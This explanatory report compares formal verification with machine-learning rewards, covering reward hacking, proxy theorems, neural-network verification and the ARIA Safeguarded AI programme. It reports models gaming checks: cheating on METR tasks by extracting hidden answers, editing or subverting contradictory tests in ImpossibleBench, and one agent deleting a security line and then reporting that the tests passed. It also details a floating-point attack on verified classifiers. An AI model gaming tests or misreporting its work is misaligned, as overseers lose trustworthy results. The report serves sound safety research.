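Engineers can sometimes build a margin into such yes-or-no assumptions by using several components and allowing for some of them to fail. A controller that takes the majority reading from three speed sensors needs to assume only that no more than one is wrong at a time. This works if the sensors fail for separate reasons. Three copies of the same faulty program would all give the same wrong answer, and Smith notes that computers built to survive hardware faults do nothing to improve the software that runs on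 them.

### Checking assumptions in use

Testing a verified system is useful because it checks the model against the real world. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague, what people still test in seL4. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified kernel configurations, speed and other timing properties, and how the kernel works with other software. People also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

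The tests have to take place in the right surroundings. Smith warns that a simulation tests only the left side of his diagram, since a simulator is itself a model. Testing the Thule system against a simulated sky without a moon would not have revealed the fault, no matter how many simulated missiles the testers included.

Real-world tests are limited too, because a few successful runs don't justify confidence in a computer as they would in a car. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which no test driver would think to try. A proof covers any number of leaves, but only if the model includes them.

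Testing before release can't show that an assumption will stay true, but engineers can have the system monitor some of its assumptions while it runs. Smith describes a simple example, an industrial robot that models where a part is, reaches for it, and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether the model was right.

A sensor could measure the speed of each train approaching the crossing. If the sensor is 200 metres away, a train at 90 km/h reaches the crossing 8 seconds after passing it, but the gate needs 10 seconds to lower. A sensor 400 metres away gives 16 seconds, so the controller can lower the gate in time if it starts as soon as it detects a train that is too fast. A monitor is useful only if it gives the system enough time to respond and the designers have decided what the response should be.

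The monitor also adds assumptions, such as that the speed sensor works. Engineers can make this one less dangerous by having the sensor send a regular signal and keeping the gate down whenever the signal stops, so that a broken sensor causes a traffic jam instead of a collision.

Nobody can build a monitor for an assumption they haven't noticed. At Thule, people monitored the system by checking its report against other things they knew. Smith worried about plans for systems that would decide on a launch within seconds, because they would leave no one time to wonder why the Soviet Union would attack while its leader was in New York. Human monitoring was fragile even at Thule. When people first recognized the problem, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

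A proof can make this kind of protection seem unnecessary. De Millo and colleagues mention Euclid, a 1970s programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. They called the danger the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system can't fail, the worse the failure will be. In a verified system, the checks most worth keeping are those on the proof's assumptions, since the proof gives no protection when one of them is false.

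## How far does the parallel with machine-learning objectives go?

Machine-learning engineers also have to state precisely what they want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can't write a formula for "drive well" or "give good advice", so they reward something they can measure. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between that reward and what they wanted. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward while the results get worse by the designers' own standard.

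In the standard early example, from 2016, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track (Skalse, Howe et al., *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). In Jackson's terms, racing well was the requirement and the scoring rule was the specification, linked by the assumption that a boat with many points is also racing well. Training produced behaviour for which that assumption was false, much as a wet runway broke the link between turning wheels and a moving aircraft.

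Language models provide newer cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless one at OpenAI, where a learned reward function gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used these models' answers to train more models, several of which became fixated on creatures.

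*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models with and without reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks that require tool use. *SpecBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, reports that in this comparison the training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### One model, three time horizons

A score can also mislead people who only want to measure a system. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

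| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

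METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Before anyone can apply this definition, someone has to decide what each task allows. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

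### When can one reward stand in for another?

Skalse and colleagues asked when designers can safely use a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

```
proxy(π) > proxy(π′)   and   true(π) < true(π′)
```

If there are no such policies, then raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

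Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the other two, by 2 to 1.

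The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| clean only the attic, on half of all days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| clean only the kitchen, every day | 0 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy close to it. Under these assumptions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they rank all the policies identically. A non-constant proxy that simplifies the true reward in a way that changes this ranking is therefore hackable.

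The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

```
value(π) = Σ reward(s, a) × visits(s, a)
```

Here visits(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If the policy can change slightly in every direction, and the two rewards use different weights, some small change raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. For the robot, cleaning the attic on an extra 10% of days and the kitchen on 20% fewer raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores doesn't prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

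For a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, the second theorem is more encouraging. Every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not reproduce the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Suppose the available policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic. Every reward that isn't constant then favours either more attic cleaning or less, so any two such rewards rank the policies in the same order or in reverse.

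Knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't help designers much. To check that a proxy is safe, they must compare it with the true reward, and they are using a proxy because they can't write the true reward down.

The first theorem also shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it. The definition even takes into account policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they concede that their definition may be too strict. When Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings, training led to reward hacking in five.

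*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the current cleaner cleans any two rooms a day, a robot that maximizes the two-room proxy does at least as well, so it is not hacking under this definition. The weaker definition makes guarantees easier to obtain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that, under certain conditions, a repaired reward is not hackable.

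A wrong model of the environment causes similar problems. Developers often train a policy in a simulator, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Such reversals are almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, and even for finite sets there is no general guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator exists. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays small, which resembles proving a property with a margin.

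### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava.

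Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

```
P(stated reward | true reward)  ∝  exp(β × V)

V = the value, by the true reward, of the behaviour
    that the stated reward produces in training
```

The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

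Suppose the robot considers three candidates that differ only in whether they value a lava square at −10, 0 or +10. The training maps have no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well under all three. Her choice gives no information about lava, and if the candidates were equally likely before, they still are. A candidate that heavily penalized dirt would become less likely, because Alice's reward sends the robot over dirt.

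The robot can now take a short route of 5 steps, one of them over lava, or a detour of 9 steps. If each step costs 1 point, the totals are:

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −15 | −5 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximized the average would still cross the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot take the detour, the route with the best worst case.

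In tests on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, a robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted the ground into the familiar types. The robot then had to find a reward, based on the raw readings, that matched the behaviour she wanted, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

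A robot this cautious also avoids good things, because the table would be the same if the unfamiliar ground were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer, as the software described earlier does when it shows an engineer a trace that distinguishes two formulas. The method also fails if no candidate reward is close to the true one.

Formal specifications have no built-in caution of this kind. A formula is either true or false of every trace, including traces its author never imagined. Engineers could borrow the idea by recording which situations they considered when they wrote a requirement. If FSM-007 came with a note that its author had considered only sensor data that stay good, a later reader would know not to rely on the formula when the data turn bad.

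### Training looks for the gaps

IronFleet's specification had a gap, as the boat's reward did, but the gap did no harm because the programmers had made the server ignore repeated requests anyway. Programmers are usually trying to make the program work as intended, so they are unlikely to make exactly the mistake that a gap would hide.

A training run is more likely than a programmer to exploit a gap in the specification by accident, because it makes many more attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a gap. Someone writing a single program will probably never do it, but a training run with a million attempts will do it about 100 times, and each success makes similar attempts more likely.

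This difference is between checking and searching, and a proof doesn't remove it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write code, with a formal verifier supplying the reward. Where a specification was weak, the model learned to write code that returned a constant or did nothing. In other tasks, the material it received included a helper function that already contained the answer, and the model's code just called that function. The verifier correctly accepted the code each time, just as it would correctly accept the sort that returns an empty list. Synthesis tools also search, which is why one of them parked a robot in another robot's way.

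The same thing can happen when the model writes the specifications. A specification whose postcondition is just "true" always passes verification, so it can receive a higher reward than a serious attempt whose proof fails. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives such specifications a reward of zero.

Researchers can seldom measure the damage directly, because they have no true score for each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured it on a task with an exact checker, in which small models explain decisions that follow from rules written as code. It trained the models with deliberately weakened checkers while the exact one scored every output in the background. In every repetition, one of the weakened checkers led to a lower true score than the exact checker did, and the difference was significant in most repetitions. The experiment covers one kind of task and one training method.

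When a language model keeps rewriting a program until the verifier accepts it, it is searching for a program that meets the specification, much as machine-learning training searches for a model that scores well on its objective. A specification that was adequate for checking a careful programmer's code may be too weak for code produced this way.

### What training does not guarantee

A valid proof guarantees that a program meets its specification wherever the proof's assumptions hold. A reward gives no such guarantee about the trained system. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often produces behaviour that scores far below the best possible on the proxy reward, and that better optimization can suddenly change that behaviour. In one case they cite, a simulated running robot started doing cartwheels and scored so highly that it broke the simulator. Good behaviour early in training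 is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

A system can learn the wrong behaviour even when its reward function is correct. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching a charger may learn to go to the window if the charger was always by the window in training. When the charger is by the door, the robot still goes to the window, although the reward function would correctly score this as a failure. Retraining with a corrected reward therefore only makes good behaviour more likely, whereas proving a program against a corrected specification guarantees that the program meets it.

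Rewards also come in degrees, whereas a requirement in a proof either holds or fails, so a slightly wrong reward may still lead to good results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that select outputs by a proxy score, and finds that selecting more strictly can improve the true result up to a "hacking threshold" and then make it worse. The paper proves that, under broad conditions, at most one such turning point exists. Developers who can measure the true result on a sample, for example with human ratings, can stop near the best setting.

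But because rewards are added together, a contradiction can go unnoticed. Suppose a designer takes the two earlier requirements, to grant after each request and to withhold the grant after each cancellation, and assigns them rewards of 1 point and 2 points respectively. When both signals arrive together, granting earns 1 point and withholding earns 2, so training favours withholding. A synthesis tool would have reported that the requirements were unrealizable. Training still produces a system, and the rewards act as a priority rule that the designer may not have intended.

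### Contradictions in written principles

Developers of language models also state what they want in ordinary English. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which combine objectives, prohibitions and rules with strategies for resolving conflicts between them.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for conflicts that such documents leave open. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over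 70,000 of them.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they chose because it was the only detailed public document of its kind. Three language models judged each answer, which failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

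Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as signs of a fault in the document, and some of their examples support this. For example, when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, refusing it can break the principle "assume best intentions", while answering can break a safety principle.

But an acceptable answer may exist even when all five models fail to give one. In another example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers note that the Model Spec says no topic is off limits and tells the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. If the tobacco example applies to the vaccine essay too, the models missed an acceptable answer. With a formal specification, a tool could search for an acceptable answer or prove that none exists, but nobody can do this for a document whose terms are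 open to interpretation.

The judges agreed only moderately with each other, with each pair giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. One model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis for friends. One judge approved because the document lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests, while another disapproved because users are allowed to have their own material transformed. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the disagreement also involved judges from other companies.

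Models can be inconsistent even about a fixed list of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that a model may flag a violation when given one rule, yet flag none in the same situation when that rule is part of a longer list. Every model tested did this often, and more often as the lists grew. In logic, anything that violates a requirement also violates any set of requirements that includes it. The paper acknowledges that interpreting one rule in light of others can be legitimate, as it is in law, but a model that does this silently may be adding exceptions nobody approved.

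### Tests that contradict the instructions

Contradictions are easier to study in programming tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing tasks in two ways. The first changes an expected answer so that the test contradicts the task description, for example by requiring f(2) to be 5 when it should be 4. The second keeps the original test and adds the altered copy, so that the two tests contradict each other. They instructed the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so it could pass only by violating those instructions.

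Among tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of short programming problems with a changed answer.

A program can pass tests that require both f(2) = 4 and f(2) = 5. The tests contradict each other only if f always gives the same answer to the same input and "=" means equality, and the programming language guarantees neither. Given such tests, some models edited them. Others wrote a function that counts how often it has run and changes its answer accordingly, or returned an object that compares as equal to everything.

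The prompt's wording made a large difference on short problems with contradictory tests. When told to follow the description, pass all the tests and not modify them, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time. No honest program could have met those instructions. Under a stricter prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. This instruction works like the priority rule for requests and cancellations, because it gives the model an honest way to obey.

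Contradictory instructions don't explain all of the cheating. A third prompt did not ask the models to pass the tests, and both still cheated more than 85% of the time. Asking for good behaviour can also fail. MIRI lists results in which reward hacking rose from 80% to 95% after a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

Giving the model a way to call for help was more effective for some models. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The problem persists in newer models. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although differences in wording make this figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

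Biyani and Dvijotham also show that a corrupted test can lead an agent to do damage. One agent deleted a line that protected users' login sessions because the test required it, even though the task had explicitly said to keep that line. The agent then reported that all the tests passed.

Their tool looks for the contradiction before an agent starts work. One agent formalizes the description without seeing the tests, and a separate agent, which runs on the same language model, formalizes the tests. Lean then checks a proof of this statement:

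```
¬∃ f.  Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)        no program f meets both
```

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool proved a contradiction in 51.1% of the altered tasks. It wrongly found no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for a language model that only gave its opinion, but it returned no verdict in about a third of cases. On unaltered tasks, the tool raised false alarms more often than the language model did, 6.0% against 2.3%.

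Lean can check the proof but not the two translations. The researchers inspected 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task. The tool also assumes that f is an ordinary function from inputs to outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that counts its calls. The tool found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects and proved eight of those nine.

### Which lessons carry over

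Testing a specification against known wrong answers is the formal technique that transfers most easily to machine learning. Before training, an engineer can describe behaviour nobody would want, such as a boat going in circles, and see how the reward function scores it. During training, the system will still find gaps the engineer missed, so someone also has to keep checking its highest-scoring behaviour. This is necessary even when the score is rising, because the score would also rise if the system were exploiting a gap.

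Checking instructions for contradictions first is also worthwhile, at least when they are precise enough to formalize. For less precise instructions, the results from *ImpossibleBench* support telling a model which instruction takes priority and giving it a way to stop. Both take little effort, but the results for Claude Opus 4.1 show that developers need to test them on each model.

A proof shows that a system meets its specification if the assumptions hold and the tools are correct, so engineers can concentrate their doubts on the assumptions and the tools. Training gives them no such conditional guarantee. Even with a perfect reward and a perfect simulator, they would be unsure what the system had learned, so they would have to test the trained system, including in rooms where the charger is not by the window.

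## Can formal guarantees cover an AI system in the open world?

Researchers can check a trained neural network with proofs as well as tests. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function that turns numbers, such as pixel values, into a score for each possible label, so a theorem can cover every input in a region, as it can for a hand-written program. It is harder to find a region and a property to prove that correspond to something people want.

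### What researchers prove about image classifiers

Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a stop sign". Researchers who verify image classifiers often prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at a picture x if it gives the same label to every picture within a distance ε of x. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, measure the distance by the pixel value that changes most:

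```
for every picture y:
    |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i   →   label(y) = label(x)
```

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the theorem covers every copy of x in which no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the full range, including copies that an attacker designed to fool the network.

The formula doesn't mention what the picture shows. A network that labels everything "cat" is robust at every picture, so somebody still has to check that the label of x is right. The formula also doesn't cover some changes that people would hardly notice. If a white digit on a black background moves slightly to the left, some pixels change from 0 to 1, which is ten times the permitted change.

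A network can be robust at every possible picture only if it gives them all the same label, which would make it useless. If a picture of a 3 is blended into a picture of an 8 in ten equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any step. A network that was robust at every blend would therefore keep the same label all the way from the 3 to the 8, and this argument works for any two pictures. Researchers instead prove robustness at chosen pictures, and those proofs don't cover the new pictures a network receives in use.

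### When the computer rounds

Even when local robustness has been verified, it can fail on the computer that runs the network. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

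Jia and Rinard turned this into an attack on networks that a verifier had declared robust. The verifier looks for the permitted picture on which the original label has the smallest lead over its nearest rival, and declares the network robust if that lead is above zero. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a picture until the verifier only just declares the network robust there.
2. Have the verifier find the permitted picture with the smallest lead.
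3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels, and keep those that reduce the lead when the real software runs.

The experiment used 32 pictures from each of two standard collections and five implementations of the same calculation, which makes 320 cases. In 82 of them, the attack found a picture that the verifier had ruled out. Failure rates varied by implementation. One method for graphics cards failed in 8 of its 64 cases, and a faster but less precise one failed in 32. These rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because the attack looks for borderline ones.

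Verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and claiming the result only for 0.09999 may not fix the problem, because nobody has shown that the rounding errors fit inside that margin, and a network can magnify them by multiplying its scores by ten million. The level crossing had a similar margin, but its engineers knew how much a given error in the train's speed would matter. Jia and Rinard prefer either to calculate a bound on the rounding error, which is valid only for particular implementations, or to restrict the network's numbers so that rounding removes the error. For example, if every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and every implementation's error is less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

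### Aircraft that must not collide

The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have inputs with a physical meaning. They include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and both speeds. The output is a piece of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". An engineer can therefore write a property like this one:

```
the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards us
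    →  the advice is not "clear of conflict"
```

Once "close" is defined as a number and "straight ahead" as a range of angles, the specification covers a continuous range of encounters, without anyone having to choose examples first. A pilot could read it and object to it.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such properties on a prototype of the system. This is difficult because each unit in these networks outputs max(0, x), which has two cases, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex temporarily lets a unit's output differ from max(0, x), corrects these mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. This let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the networks used for images, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the method can work on real systems.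 But Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Jia and Rinard mention that researchers have seen it give occasional wrong results.

The property above covers only the advice. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, how quickly the advised aircraft turns, and what the other pilot does.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

To prove anything about collisions, engineers need a description of the surroundings as well as the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to provide one for AI systems in general. A "guaranteed safe" system would come with a quantitative guarantee based on three components, for which they list weaker and stronger versions:

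| Component | What it must supply | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | what may happen after each action by the AI | a trained simulator nobody can inspect | causal models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | which effects are acceptable | a text in ordinary language that another AI interprets | precise statements whose every part people have audited |
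| Verifier | evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model | a standard set of tests | a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

In this report's terms, the world model contains the domain assumptions, and the "safety specification" is a requirement, because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide collectively how much risk to allow.

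The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. It can assign some events a probability, such as a 2% chance that a component fails this year. When the probability is unknown, the model includes a set of possibilities, and the guarantee must hold for each of them.

The AI can remain a black box. If it proposes a plan for running a power grid, the verifier can check the plan before anyone carries it out, without knowing what the AI learned in training. This avoids the problem that a correct reward does not guarantee a well-behaved system, but the guarantee now depends on the world model and the specification.

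### Is the world too complicated?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence that could help to make a pathogen. To predict whether an unfamiliar virus is harmful, the model would need to represent what the virus does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls the idea "so wildly past the state of the art" that he has trouble describing it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

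One of their replies is that the model can include its own chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

For a system that acts once a second, this gives:

| Chance of error per step | Guarantee for one day | Guarantee for 30 days |
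|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 91.7% | 7.5% |
| one in a billion | 99.99% | 99.7% |

The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify ε. A billion seconds is almost 32 years, so nobody can establish the second row just by watching the system run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. They also want monitors that detect when the model is wrong and a backup system that takes over, since nobody can simply switch off a self-driving car on a motorway.

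Another reply is to describe people conservatively. The model allows everything a pedestrian could do, and the car must be safe in every case. Suppose a pedestrian one metre from the lane can run at 3 metres per second, and so can enter it in a third of a second. Even if the car reacts instantly, braking at 7 metres per second squared will stop it in that time only if it is travelling at about 8 km/h or less. A car with this guarantee would have to drive that slowly past every busy pavement. The engineers could assume that pedestrians don't run into traffic, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover those who do.

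Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This does not follow, because the AI only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

Proponents of formal guarantees are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. But making the beliefs explicit does not make them accurate enough for a useful bound.

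Narrower guarantees require much less modeling. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the requirement is only that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list, the proof does not need a model of the human body. It would not cover a new virus that is not on the list.

### Who defines harm?

A specification such as "the AI never causes harm" has a separate problem, which is that people disagree about what counts as harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues give each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and choose a default value for what would normally happen. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

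Suppose an AI recommends drug A, and the patient recovers slowly, an outcome worth 0.6. Drug B would have led to an outcome worth 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. Someone has to choose the default and put a value on a slow recovery before there is anything to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying this definition of harm in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

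The best answer from proponents of formal guarantees is to define safety for the whole system. No formula describes when a car has correctly recognized a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision using positions and sizes. This works where the harm is physical and easy to identify. It doesn't help much with a chatbot, whose advice may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a black-box model.

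Proponents of formal guarantees note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification of what the AI should do, so the difficulty of writing one isn't unique to their approach. That is true, but a bad specification does more damage to a guarantee than to a test.

### Bounds and certificates

Some of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Critics point out that engineers estimate how often bridges and drones fail, rather than claiming to prove that they never will. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly accept this, since their definition of a guarantee allows an upper limit on the probability of failure. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least such a limit, and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. His evidence that proofs are feasible is a toy example in which software extracted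 an addition algorithm from a neural network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it adds any numbers correctly.

The definition also allows estimates that would become accurate only with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate may be far from the truth when somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on. Dalrymple and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that strong guarantees need at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked.

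A certificate must also apply to the machine actually in use. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the program answering her is the one in the proof. Proponents hope for hardware that reveals tampering and can identify itself, with proofs that extend down to the physical components. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 document on the aims of a British research programme, Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work.

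### What the British programme has delivered

The programme is the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for particular applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

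Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

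According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a funding call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, that offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build critical software components with proofs about their security.

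The results so far are preliminary. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA's account of the programme includes no example of an AI system already in use with a quantitative safety guarantee. The original idea remains untested in practice, where it would matter most, though the programme has a year left.

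Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because formal methods have worked there before. Ammann cites an American project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. He expects a proof checker to be much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. An AI can still exploit a proof checker if the specification is weak, as the models that learned to return constants did. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people examine the specifications and assumptions, which she expects to be mainly what people will need to trust.

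This shift also changes what the guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to limit an AI system's effects on the world, while most of the new projects would verify software that an AI helps to write. To prove a firewall correct, engineers must describe network traffic and a computer, which they know how to do, but they don't need to define harm. A verified firewall could keep an AI-assisted attacker out of a power station, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving someone dangerous advice.
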